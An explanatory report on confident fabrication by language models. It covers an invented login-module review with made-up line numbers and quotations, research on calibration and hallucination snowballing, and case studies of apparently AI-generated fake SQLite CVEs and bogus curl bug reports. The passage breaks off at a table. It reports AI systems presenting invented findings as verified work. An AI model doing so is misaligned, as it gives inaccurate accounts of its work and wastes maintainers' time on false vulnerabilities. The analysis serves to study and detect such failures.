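# Confident fabrication by language models: invented security findings and invented quotations

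## How a model can write about a file it has not read

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People use these models to answer questions, summarise documents and, increasingly, write and check software. The models sometimes produce statements that sound plausible but are false or unsupported by the supplied material. Researchers call this hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the term in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, but note that it has little in common with human hallucination.

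Fabrication is a kind of hallucination in which a model presents a specific detail, such as a function, line number, quotation or test result, as something it found or read, although the detail has no source. The source is the code, document, web page, tool output or other material that the detail supposedly comes from. A fabrication is confident when the model presents it without any sign of doubt.

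### An invented example

The following case is made up. A developer asks a model to review a company's login module against "the attached security policy". The attachment should have been an archive holding both the module's code and the policy, but the upload failed, and only the typed request reaches the model. The model returns this:

> High severity: session fixation. On line 142, `validate_login()` keeps the old session identifier after a successful login. An attacker who planted that identifier beforehand can take over the account. Section 4.3 of the policy reads: "Applications must issue a new session identifier after every successful login." Calling `regenerate_session()` before the function returns would fix this.

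Session fixation is a well-known type of flaw, and the advice is sound in general. The model invented the line number, both function names, the section number and the quoted clause.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model as a system that takes the words so far and assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which is a word or part of a word). In the book's example, after "So long and thanks for", a model gives 44% to "all", 33% to "the", 15% to "your" and 8% to "that". The program draws one of these at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes a new set. If it adds "all", the probability of "the" rises to 77%. A model answers a request the same way, because in the training text answers tend to follow questions, and a security review tends to follow a request for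 one.

The model does not open the policy at any step in this procedure. If the file arrived, its words are part of the context, the text on which the model bases each prediction, and they change the probabilities. Otherwise, the probabilities depend on the request and on what the model learned in training.

A missing file also leaves nothing in the context to mark its absence, while the words "the attached security policy" are still there. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) explains hallucinations through learned associations between sequences of tokens, and lists false premises in the input among the things that strengthen a wrong association. The developer's request contains such a premise, that the policy is attached. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models can detect passages removed from a document, and found that they do this poorly but improve a great deal when a placeholder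 marks the gap. This fits the hypothesis that attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens, cannot easily represent something that is absent. *Beyond Facts* (2025) observed that models sometimes invent a missing article to carry on with a task.

### Form before facts

Most of what a model can do comes from pretraining, in which it predicts the next token across billions of tokens of text and an algorithm adjusts it after each error. Published vulnerability reports usually give a type of flaw, a function, a line, the impact, and a fix, so the model practices that sequence on each report it trains on. Those reports probably don't include the line on which a particular company's login module handles sessions.

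In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on artificial biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer, and tracked how well the models predicted each attribute. Very early in training, the models learned the overall distribution of values for each attribute. They then plateaued for a long time, doing about as well as an ideal predictor that had those statistics but no information about any individual. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. The models started to link particular people to particular values only after the plateau. The models were small and the text was synthetic, but the pattern held across changes in model size, learning rate and architecture.

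A model that has never received the login module is in roughly the same position as those models during the stall. Its training lets it predict that a function name belongs at this point in the report and what such names look like, but not which name is correct.

Invented academic references show the same split, in that each field looks correct by itself but the combination matches no publication. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes real-sounding surnames from the right field joined into author lists that belong to no paper, identifiers with valid syntax that lead nowhere, and titles that are near-paraphrases of real ones. In software, *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a call to `np.linear_regression`, a well-formed name for a function that NumPy does not have. It singles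 out private codebases, which is where a company's login module usually sits, as a particular risk because models have seen little of them in training.

### One line number or two hundred

Consider the moment just after the model has produced "On line". With or without the file, nearly all the probability goes to numbers, because numbers follow those words in security reports. What changes is how the probability divides among them. (For simplicity, treat a line number as a single token.)

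If the code is in the context and the session handling is on line 142, the model may put 97% of the probability on 142 and scatter the other 3% over other numbers. Without the file, nothing favours one line over another, and the probability may spread over 200 numbers at 0.5% each. Entropy, the usual measure of a distribution's spread, is about 0.4 bits with the file and 7.6 bits without it.

Sampling picks a line number whether or not the model has been given the file, and if it picks 142, the reader sees "line 142" in both cases. An ordinary chat window does not show whether the model gave that number a probability of 97% or 0.5%. Always choosing the most likely number does not solve this. A number with a probability of 0.6% is still chosen if the other 199 are each slightly less likely, and the same invented line will then tend to come back every time the developer repeats the request,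 which makes the answer look reliable.

Kalai and colleagues report a real exchange that resembles the flat case. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if the date was known. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. A reader who saw only one of these answers would have taken it for a looked-up fact.

The even 0.5% is an idealisation, and real models probably do worse. When Zucchet and colleagues tested their models on people who had never appeared in training, the models confidently favoured wrong values instead of keeping to general statistics. This began at the same time as the models started to learn facts about the people they had seen. The models were still less confident about unseen people than about seen ones. A real model might therefore put 10% or 20% on some line number for no good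 reason, which would make it seem better informed than it is, but its probabilities would still differ somewhat depending on whether it had the file.

Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of language, and derive a formal lower bound on the error rate from that. They point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time, so word-by-word production is not the cause.

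### Quotation marks and tone

Readers assume that words in quotation marks were copied from a source, and in published text they usually were. When a model generates text, an opening quotation mark is just another token and does not trigger a separate copying step. It makes text in the style of the quoted source more likely. After "Section 4.3 of the policy reads", for example, the likely continuation is a short sentence containing "must".

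Models can quote a text accurately when they have it in their context. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave fourteen models sections of clinical guidelines and 222 questions, told them to back each claim with an exact quotation, and checked the quotations by string matching, allowing for ellipses and differences in formatting. Every quotation from Claude Opus 5 passed, as did nearly all of those from most other models, but the pass rate for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was 69%. Quotation marks from a strong recent model are therefore decent evidence that it copied the words, provided the source was in its context. The developer with the failed upload can't tell from the quotation marks whether it was.

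The assertive tone also comes from the training text. A human auditor writes "line 142" without hedging because they have looked at that line, but the text records only the wording. Later training seems to reinforce this tone. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises research finding that models favour helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty and use few hedges. When researchers asked models to state their confidence in explanations of their reasoning, it averaged 94%, regardless of the quality of the explanation.

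### How one invented detail supports the next

Once the model has written "142" as the line number, that number becomes part of the context for what it generates next. The model generates a function name to fit the line, a flaw to fit the function, a policy clause to fit the flaw, and a fix to fit all of them. The details agree because the model generated each one from the earlier ones, so their agreement is only weak corroboration, though a reader may well be persuaded by it.

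A model's uncertainty also tends to show at the start of an invented passage, because the later words are easier to predict from the earlier ones. After "Applications must issue a new session", for example, the word "identifier" is easy to predict whatever the policy. Jurafsky and Martin describe a game that Claude Shannon devised around 1950, in which people guess a text letter by letter and make most of their mistakes at the beginnings of words. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, found a similar pattern in four open models, using texts in which annotators had marked the hallucinated passages. Entropy separated the first token of such a passage from ordinary tokens fairly well, scoring near 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the score for later tokens was barely above 0.5. Even the first-token signal varied a lot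 from one response to another.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the same fading in the Qwen3 family of open models, where entropy jumps at the first unsupported claim and falls by half within a single token. An unsupported claim also made it likelier that the next claim would be unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. The effect remained when Chakrabarti looked only at responses that mixed supported and unsupported claims, which suggests that it isn't just a result of errors clustering on hard topics. As further evidence, Chakrabarti prevented between 21% and 60% of the second fabrications by steering the choice of tokens between two claims away from those where the model departed unusually far from a stronger one.

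The model could have caught some of the later errors. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that the models often answered wrongly and then justified with further false claims. When shown those false claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models had the knowledge to reject these claims, but the text they had already written had more influence on what they wrote next.

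### Doubt in the model and doubt on the page

Internal uncertainty is doubt measurable in a model's probabilities, in disagreement among its repeated answers, or in its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it computes. A hedge is wording that lowers the stated certainty, such as "probably" or "I have not seen the file". Abstention means declining to answer or saying that the information is missing. In the login example, internal uncertainty is high at the line number, but the text contains no hedge. Next-token generation does not by itself turn internal uncertainty into a hedge.

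The model could most naturally have abstained at the start of its reply, where "I don't see an attachment" was one possible opening. Abstaining became unlikely after "High severity", and even less likely after "On line". Models can abstain. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), two models filled 71% and 90% of the gaps in their reference material by default, and adding one sentence of instruction reduced those rates to 0% and 6%.

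A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. A calibrated model can still fabricate. If each of the 200 lines is equally likely to be the right one, the flat distribution is perfectly calibrated, because it gives line 142 a probability of 0.5% and line 142 is right one time in 200. The other 199 times, the developer gets a fabrication.

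What has gone wrong there is the match between the numbers and the words. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) calls this match faithful calibration and scores a response of L sentences as

F = 1 − (1/L) · Σ |dec(s) − conf(s)|

where conf(s) is the model's internal confidence in sentence s and dec(s) is its decisiveness, or how certain the sentence sounds to a reader. "The flaw is on line 142" has a decisiveness of about 1. With an internal confidence of 0.005, it scores 0.005. "I have not seen the file, so any line number would be a guess" would do far better, and the model would need no more information to produce it.

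How certain a sentence sounds depends partly on who reads it. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages to mark the range of confidence that various expressions conveyed. Even in English, the average range was 23 percentage points wide. They also compared four measures of a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across repeated answers, hedges in the text, and finally numbers that the model stated outright. A user who asks the model how sure it is about line 142 is thus relying on the worst calibrated of the four.

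### Three failures that look alike

Besides inventing detail, the model could alter a real passage in the login review. Suppose the upload had worked, and section 4.3 of the real policy read "Applications should issue a new session identifier once a day." The model might quote it with "must" instead of "should" and "after every successful login" instead of "once a day". A reader who checks only that the document and section exist would miss the change. Comparing the quotation with the original word by word, which a program can do, would reveal it.

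Suppose instead that the quotation is exact and `validate_login()` keeps the old identifier on line 142, but another component replaces it a moment later. The details are correct, but there is no vulnerability, so the finding is a false positive. Reading line 142 is not enough to discover this, because the reader has to understand how the program behaves.

Some cases are hard to classify. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a court filing that correctly cites a real case but attributes to it a quotation the opinion does not contain. The quoted words reflect legal principles found in that line of cases, but the sentence has no source, so it is a fabrication as this report uses the term. Verma follows a narrower legal usage, in which fabrication means citing an authority that does not exist and everything else is misrepresentation. Exact quotations can also mislead. In the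 clinical test, 98% of Claude Opus 5's claims came with a verbatim quotation, but the quotations fully supported only 37% of the claims; most of the rest had partial support.

Automated checks catch some of these errors far more easily than others. Verma took real legal citations, altered some of them, and gave them to fourteen model configurations along with the text of the cited page or case. The models noticed at least 93% of the time when a citation pointed to an unrelated case, but when it pointed to the wrong page of the right case, they caught between 37% and 61% of the errors in court opinions. They often accepted a wrong page because it dealt with the right topic.

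## The invented SQLite vulnerabilities of July 2026

In the last week of July 2026, public vulnerability databases listed a series of severe but nonexistent flaws in SQLite, a small database engine that runs in phones, browsers and many other products. The reports came from a newly created GitHub account with 55 advisories, which are write-ups of a vulnerability, the versions it affects and the fix. In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, Berger (2026) published detailed tests of six of the advisories for the software company JFrog. JFrog's broader audit classed 54 of the 55 as complete fabrications.

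The advisories look much like the invented review of the login module. They contain function names, line numbers, plausible flaws and, in one case, a fix. But SQLite's code is public, so anyone could check the details against it. The organisations that number and score vulnerabilities still published the entries.

### How a flaw gets a number and a score

A CVE (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Each has an identifier, such as CVE-2026-51302, so that vendors, security teams and scanning tools can all use the same name for a flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the identifiers and publish the records. Many are software makers that number the flaws in their own products. SQLite's developers have not taken on that role, and in such cases the job usually falls to MITRE, a US non-profit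 that acts as the assigner of last resort.

Almost anyone can request a CVE number through a web form. MITRE's policy requires the requester to identify the affected product, categorise the flaw and express a "good-faith belief" that it is unique and valid. Before publishing, MITRE assesses "to the extent practical" whether there is reasonable evidence of the flaw and whether its essential details are already public. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025), in force that July, require assigners to determine that a vulnerability exists, but leave much to their experience and judgment. They also let an assigner of last resort limit its effort, for example by not notifying a supplier that has no numbering authority. Berger points out that no step requires anyone to reproduce the bug.

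*Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (Coopersmith, 2026) describes CVE assignment as an "honor system". Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, explains that assigners often can't verify a report on software they don't make, because they lack the funding or don't have the software and the environment in which the flaw is supposed to appear.

Other bodies then add a severity score, usually on the CVSS scale, which runs from 0 to 10. A formula computes the score from answers to fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and how much data could leak. An analyst can answer all of these from the advisory's description, so a score of 9.8 only means that the flaw would be very serious if the description were true.

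The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), whose experts used to analyse and validate incoming records by hand. A surge of reports led them to pause most of that work in February 2024, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA and others have tried to take on the paused work. The Next Web's *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented* puts the backlog at more than 27,000 reports by the end of 2025.

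### From publication to rejection

According to the history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), MITRE reserved that number on 7 June and published the record on 27 July, so the submitter had probably been at work for weeks before the advisories drew any attention. Copies spread within minutes. NCSC-NL's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), from the Dutch national cybersecurity centre, dates its first version to 15:41 UTC that day. Twenty minutes later, an automatic import created the ticket *CVE-2026-51302 sqlite* (2026) at Red Hat, a major commercial Linux vendor. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) repeated the description in Spain's national feed.

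The first rebuttal came the next day. That morning, Nair (2026), in *CVE-2026-51296 sqlite*, had passed another of the advisories to Fedora, a community version of Linux. Petr Khartskhaev, who was handling the ticket, looked at the code and closed it in under five hours as "completely bogus", along with a similar ticket, *CVE-2026-51298 sqlite* (Nair, 2026). Khartskhaev reported having "no idea how they ended up as CVEs".

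A little over an hour after that, the Dutch feed recorded its first severity score for CVE-2026-51302. OpenCVE's history shows a score of 9.8, added in the same update as three labels: a proof of concept exists, attackers could automate the attack, and the technical impact is total. The first label was accurate, since the advisory included a proof of concept (an input or program meant to trigger the flaw), but running it triggers nothing. Berger reports that the NVD flagged the entries as critical and that CISA agreed. It isn't clear how much of this was NIST's own judgement, since NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026) credits the classification of the weakness to CISA and has no NIST assessment on the newest version of the severity scale.

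Just after midnight UTC on 29 July, the Dutch feed added Red Hat's assessment, a severity score of 10.0, and linked the flaw to 21 product entries. Scores of 9.8 and 10.0 differ only on whether a successful attack reaches beyond the vulnerable component. Red Hat described the impact as critical, citing remote code execution that required no complex attack methods or user action. This explanation follows entirely from the original description, so a reader who looked the flaw up in the American, Dutch, Spanish and Red Hat databases was reading one unverified claim four times. The NVD page listed MITRE as the entry's source, although MITRE had not found the flaw.

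Richard Hipp, SQLite's author, learned of the entries that morning, when security analysts began emailing about them. In *Fake CVEs against SQLite*, Hipp (2026) warned users that there were "many dozen" of them, that a random sample had turned up no valid ones, and that users could probably assume any new CVE against SQLite was fake. By the time JFrog published its tests on 30 July, Red Hat had cut its score from 10.0 to 7.6. MITRE withdrew the batch on 31 July, stating that further investigation had shown "it was not a security issue".

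Hipp wrote on 4 August that MITRE had never contacted SQLite's developers. One participant in the forum thread argued that the rules required MITRE to do so, but the exemption for assigners of last resort seems to cover the omission. The next revision of the rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August and kept that exemption. Another participant suggested that SQLite become its own numbering authority. Hipp looked at the procedure and declined because he already had enough process to deal with. MITRE's plans for the second half of 2026 include checking that a request really comes from the supplier, collecting better data at the start, and adding tools to help decide whether a report is real and how serious it is.

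The withdrawal did not correct every copy of the entries. OSV's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) still had the full description and a High score of 7.5 in a version dated 1 August, the day after the withdrawal, and many developers' tools consult OSV's database. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-51300* still opens with "A flaw was found in SQLite," although it now includes a statement that the company's own analysis found its products unaffected and that SQLite's developers call the entry fictitious.

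### CVE-2026-51302

According to the advisory, a function in SQLite 3.41 called `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg` improperly releases some temporary registers, and another, `exprComputeOperands`, then keeps using the freed memory. This would let a remote attacker crash the program, read sensitive data or possibly run code by supplying a malicious statement in SQL, the language of database queries.

This would be a use-after-free, a common and dangerous flaw in programs written in C. It occurs when a program releases a block of memory but later uses an old pointer to it. By then the block may hold different data, and an attacker who controls that data can sometimes take over the program.

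SQLite 3.41 has no function called `exprComputeOperands`. Berger traced the function to two changes that the developers made in mid-2025, so version 3.41 could not have called it.

The claim about `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg` is wrong in a more basic way, because that function frees no memory. SQLite turns each query into a small program that keeps intermediate values in numbered slots called registers. When SQLite has finished with a register, `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg` adds its number, a plain integer, to a list of numbers available for reuse. This can't leave behind a pointer to freed memory, and Berger concludes that a use-after-free here is impossible by design.

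The function's name may explain the mistake. C functions with "release" in their names often do free something, and descriptions of this type of flaw usually pair a function that frees memory with another that reads it afterwards. A model could complete that pattern from little more than the two names. A careless human who hadn't read the function could write the same thing.

### JFrog's tests and the other five entries

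JFrog's researchers cloned SQLite's official repository and checked out the tagged source of versions 3.41.0, 3.51.2 and 3.51.3. A tag marks the exact state of the code at a release, so they could look up each function and line in the version the advisory named. They also compiled official releases in isolated containers, so that other software on the machine wouldn't affect the result, and ran each proof of concept exactly as written.

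They ran these programs under AddressSanitizer, a tool that reports any attempt to use freed memory. Without it, a normal result would have been weaker evidence, because freed memory often keeps its old contents for a while and a program with a real use-after-free may still run normally.

CVE-2026-51302's query ran without a crash. The other five entries fared no better:

| Entry and score | Claim | What the source shows | Proof of concept |
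|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51303 (9.8) | `ExprListDelete()` leaves stale back-references, and version 3.51.3 fixes this | No sign of such back-references; `expr.c` did not change between 3.51.2 and 3.51.3 | Invalid SQL, which the parser rejects |
| CVE-2026-51300 (9.1) | `sqlite3ExprDelete()` fails to clear a pointer, at lines 1012 and 1026 of `expr.c` | Line 1012 is a comment and line 1026 allocates memory | Runs normally, with no memory errors |
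| CVE-2026-51297 (8.8) | `jsonBlobEdit()` uses data that `jsonParseFree()` has freed | Version 3.41.0 has no `jsonBlobEdit()` | Stops at malformed JSON |
| CVE-2026-51296 (7.5) | `jsonRemoveFunc` uses freed memory, at lines 3555 and 3575 of `json.c` | In 3.41.0 the file has 2,706 lines | Stops at malformed JSON |
| CVE-2026-51304 (7.5) | Code reads a sorting list after `sqlite3ExprListDelete(pOrderBy)` frees it | The function takes two arguments, and SQLite clears the pointer straight after the call | Returns correctly sorted results |

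Three of the six proofs of concept, including the one for CVE-2026-51302, ran normally. The other three stopped at an error in the input before reaching the allegedly flawed code. This suggests that the submitter never tried them, but it doesn't show whether the code has a flaw. For those three entries, the case against the advisory depends on reading the source code.

Some errors in the source details are also more serious than others. The wrong argument count in CVE-2026-51304 might be shorthand, since people often leave out a routine argument when describing a call in prose. The claimed fix in CVE-2026-51303 is much harder to excuse, because comparing the two releases takes one command and shows that the repair to `expr.c` never happened.

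JFrog published tests for six of the 55 advisories, and Khartskhaev checked a seventh, CVE-2026-51298. For the rest, the verdict relies on JFrog's statement alone. JFrog found a real bug in one of the 55, although nobody had verified that advisory's CVE metadata, and Berger doesn't say which one it was.

MITRE's withdrawal of the whole batch may therefore have removed a true report along with the false ones. Besides SQLite, the account's advisories covered an image library and ESP32-audioI2S, an audio library for small devices. exploitDog's *CVE-2026-51274* (2026) preserves a rejected entry, apparently from the same batch, about a memory error in the audio library's parser for synchronised song lyrics. An advisory from VulnCheck, a threat intelligence company, also describes a memory error in the library's lyrics processing and credits a named finder. The two descriptions differ in detail,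 and nobody has shown that they concern the same bug or that it is the one JFrog meant.

### Real lines under the wrong version

Some of these entries are less clearly fabricated. Khartskhaev noticed that lines 3555 to 3575 of `json.c`, which don't exist in version 3.41.0, do exist in the newest branch of SQLite and contain code of the kind that CVE-2026-51296 and CVE-2026-51298 describe. Khartskhaev concluded that the submitter had meant version 3.53.4. The record for CVE-2026-51302 fits this explanation, because it links to the newest copy of `expr.c`, and `exprComputeOperands` has been part of SQLite since 2025.

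A model may have had real source code in its context when it wrote these advisories. If so, it copied the line numbers in `json.c` correctly but invented the version number and the flaw. JFrog's tests would then be less conclusive, because a proof of concept that does nothing in 3.41.0 might still work in a version with the relevant code.

It probably wouldn't help the advisories much. Khartskhaev read the newer JSON code and found that the function returns immediately each time it frees the object, so no later step could use the freed object. The reproducer also failed. Berger's objection to CVE-2026-51302 concerns how `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg` works, and an additional caller would not turn a list of integers into freed memory.

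These entries contain fabricated details if read as descriptions of version 3.41, but at least two of them look more like false positives when checked against the newest version. A reader who found the cited lines in the newest source might have taken the match as confirmation.

### Which errors a reader could see

Readers could find some clues without opening SQLite's code. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) shows the record as MITRE first published it, with "n/a" for the vendor, product and version, although the description names SQLite 3.41. Berger counts empty or contradictory product fields among the warning signs. But a participant in Hipp's forum thread says MITRE often leaves these fields as "n/a", so this is weak evidence that an entry is false.

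The link to the newest source file was a better clue, since it didn't match the version in the text. Berger also recommends looking for a link to the commit or pull request that fixed the flaw, and for any mention of the flaw on the maintainers' security page. None of the six appeared on SQLite's page, though a real flaw may also be missing for its first few days.

A reader who knew how people use SQLite could have doubted the scores too. SQLite's developers explain on their page about CVEs that every past vulnerability required an attacker who could already run arbitrary SQL or supply a malicious database file, and that few real applications allow either. The 9.8 score for CVE-2026-51302 would be right only if anyone on the network could send SQL to the program without an account. This casts doubt on the severity but doesn't show whether the bug exists.

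The decisive errors were only visible in the source. Most of the checks are mechanical, and they apply to any advisory for public code:

- Search the tagged source of the named version for every function. This exposes CVE-2026-51302 and CVE-2026-51297.
- Open the file at the cited lines. This exposes CVE-2026-51296 and CVE-2026-51300, but if the lines look wrong, it is worth trying a newer version before calling them invented.
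- If the advisory names a fixed version, compare it with the release before. In CVE-2026-51303 the file with the supposed flaw had not changed.
- Compare each call with the function's definition, which shows the missing argument in CVE-2026-51304.
- Run the proof of concept on a clean build with a memory checker. Even without one, an input that fails to parse is a bad sign.

An advisory could pass all but the last of these checks and still be wrong. Somebody has to read and understand `sqlite3ReleaseTempReg` to learn that it only recycles numbers.

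### Models as checkers, and as likely authors

Hipp reports hearing from SUSE, another company that sells a version of Linux, that it had run many of the entries through Anthropic's model Claude, which concluded that they were "fabricated". This second-hand account omits how many entries SUSE tried, what it asked, and whether Claude had SQLite's source. A model that called every advisory fabricated would have done just as well on a batch like this, so we would also need to know how Claude judges genuine ones. Still, the conclusion agrees with what Berger and Khartskhaev found by hand, and a model with access to the repository could do most of the mechanical checks.

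Berger raised the concern with The Next Web that a convincing fake now takes almost no effort to produce, while checking one takes as much effort as ever. If models can do the checking, that effort falls too. But a model may also treat the advisory as real. Berger warns that an AI agent assigned to fix known vulnerabilities could search for a function that doesn't exist, then write a patch or change working code to repair an invented flaw.

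A language model probably wrote the advisories, but there is no direct proof. Berger ran them through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, and it flagged them as AI-generated. This is fairly weak evidence, because security advisories are formulaic even when people write them, and Berger gives no comparison with genuine ones. The errors in the advisories and the number that came from a single new account seem to be stronger evidence. However, the description of CVE-2026-51302 begins with a sentence in which SQLite "has a use-after-free vulnerability exists", a mistake that current models rarely make. A person may have edited the text or pasted it into a template.

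AI involvement also did not reliably indicate that a report about SQLite was false. Voss, a blogger drawing on SQLite's release notes, describes a rush of AI-assisted bug reports after version 3.53.0 came out in April 2026. The developers responded with three patch releases, and the last, 3.53.4, consisted mostly of fixes for bugs that AI had found. SQLite's maintainers therefore had good reason to read reports written with AI during the same months in which these false entries appeared.

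Outsiders don't know which model the submitter used, what the prompt was, or whether the model received any source code. A request to "find a use-after-free in this file" would presuppose a flaw, much as the developer's request in the login example presupposed an attachment. The submitter may have believed the results, or may have wanted to get credit for them or to test or pollute the catalogue. SQLite's developers complain that some hackers earn rewards based on the number and severity of the CVEs they write. Such rewards would be a motive for submitting in bulk, but there is no evidence that they motivated this submitter.

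## Security reports to the curl project, 2023 to 2026

SQLite's developers learned of the invented flaws only after other organisations had published them. That is less likely to happen to curl, a program and library for transferring data over networks, because the project is its own CVE Numbering Authority and decides which reports about its code get a CVE entry. The maintainers can reject fabricated reports before they are published as CVEs, but they have to refute them.

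curl has about 180,000 lines of C code and an estimated 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, has written about its security reports for years and publishes the rejected ones. From 2019 until January 2026 curl also ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported genuine flaws. Most reports came through HackerOne, a platform that manages such programmes.

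### Two reports from late 2023

Stenberg's January 2024 post *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* describes two early cases. In October 2023, the day before curl was due to disclose a serious flaw, CVE-2023-38545, a user wrongly reported that the code changes for it had already leaked onto the internet. The report combined details of older curl flaws, whose fixes were public as intended, into a new story. The user said they had used Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, so Stenberg could close the report quickly.

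The other case took longer. On 28 December, *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling* (hackers_, 2024) reported that curl used `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits the destination. The report linked to a line of curl's code and proposed a safer function. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes without finding the overflow, then asked exactly where it happened. The answers contained one hallucination after another, and he closed the report that afternoon. A commenter on his post pointed out that the checks around the call already did what the safer function would do.

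The line was real, so the original finding was a false positive, although the reporter's later answers seem to have included fabrications. The mistake is easy to repeat because warnings about `strcpy` are common in the training text. In October 2025, another user also reported an overflow from a `strcpy` in the same file (aybanda, 2025, *curl*).

### The HTTP/3 report of May 2025

A report submitted on 4 May 2025 exhausted Stenberg's patience. In *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025), a user claimed to have found a new attack on programs that use HTTP/3, the latest version of the web's transfer protocol. A malicious server would declare that streams 3 and 7 of a connection depended on each other. This loop would supposedly corrupt curl's memory, letting an attacker crash the program or perhaps run code on the victim's machine.

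The report included what a maintainer would want: a patch to turn aioquic, a Python networking library, into the malicious server, a script to launch the attack, and output from gdb, a tool for examining a running program. The output placed the crash in a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`. The report also listed a processor register containing `0x4141414141414141`. The code for the letter A is 41, and the server in the report sends long runs of As. Security researchers look for a register full of them because it suggests that the attacker's data has overwritten memory.

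When the maintainers tried the patch, it didn't apply to the latest versions of aioquic, so they asked for a new one. According to Purdy (2025) in *Open source project curl is sick of users submitting “AI slop” vulnerabilities*, the reporter answered questions nobody had asked, such as what a cyclic dependency is, and gave basic instructions for applying a patch. The replies cited functions missing from the underlying libraries and recommended ways to secure programs other than curl, and the reporter never sent a new patch. Harry Sintonen, a security researcher whom Gooding (2025) quotes in *AI Slop Is Polluting Bug Bounty Platforms with Fake Vulnerability Reports*, adds that the reporter responded to challenges by pointing to older or newer versions of the components, with identifiers for code changes that didn't exist.

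The function in the gdb output doesn't exist. *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (Stenberg, 2026), the slides for a February 2026 talk, also lists the gdb session, the crash and the register contents as made up. These details are consistent with each other for the same reason the invented details of the login review were.

Some signs of fabrication were visible without opening curl's code. The gdb output appears under the heading "Expected Output", so it may have been only a prediction, although a later passage presents the analysis of the crash as done. The patch identifies the two versions of the file as `1a2b3c4` and `d4e5f6a`, which look made up. Its header indicates nine extra lines, but only five follow. A maintainer could easily miss these signs when the report claims that strangers can run code on users' machines, and a more careful forgery would not have them.

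*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), which covers the same talk, quotes Stenberg as saying that he was "a little bit inexperienced back then" and wasted far too much time on the report. According to Gooding, the account that submitted it appears to have collected bounties from other organisations with similar reports. Sintonen says some organisations pay because it is cheaper than hiring an expert who can check.

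At least some of these reports sounded alarming because the reporter had asked the model for that. Purdy describes a reporter who accidentally pasted the prompt into the submission, including its final instruction, "and make it sound alarming".

### What a polished false report costs

Before language models, curl's bad reports mostly came from people who searched the code for suspicious patterns or ran a scanner and passed on the results. Stenberg compares these reports to the most stupid spam emails, because he could discard them almost at once. Maintainers cannot discard a well-written report that quickly. They also cannot reject it for reading like a chatbot's work, since people with real findings also use models to translate or polish their English.

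Refuting a reported flaw is also harder than demonstrating a real one. A single input that crashes the program is enough to show that a memory error exists. To establish that there is no error, a maintainer has to trace the ways execution can reach the suspicious line and check that none is dangerous, as Stenberg did with the WebSocket code. An invented function should be quicker to dismiss, because a text search shows that it isn't in the code. But maintainers acting in good faith tend to assume that the reporter has mixed up a version or a name, so they ask. The reporter can paste the question into a chatbot and within a minute send back another page of plausible claims, each of which the maintainers have to check.

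According to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours apiece, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of work. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl, and eight such reports had arrived in the week before he wrote.

The time spent per real flaw depends heavily on the share of reports that are false. If one report in six is real, the team handles five false ones for each flaw, which takes 7.5 to 60 hours at those rates. If one in 25 is real, it handles 24, which takes 36 to 288 hours. This estimate is rough because it assumes all false reports take equally long to reject, but it explains why the team came to see the bounty as a burden.

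### How the rates fell and recovered

Stenberg calls bad AI-generated reports "slop". The term covers false positives and vague nonsense as well as fabrications, so the slop rate doesn't measure fabrication alone. His figures for confirmed vulnerabilities are more reliable, because the team reaches a verdict on each report. His post *High-Quality Chaos* (22 April 2026) puts the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities back at, or slightly above, its level before the slop.

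| When stated | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other details | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
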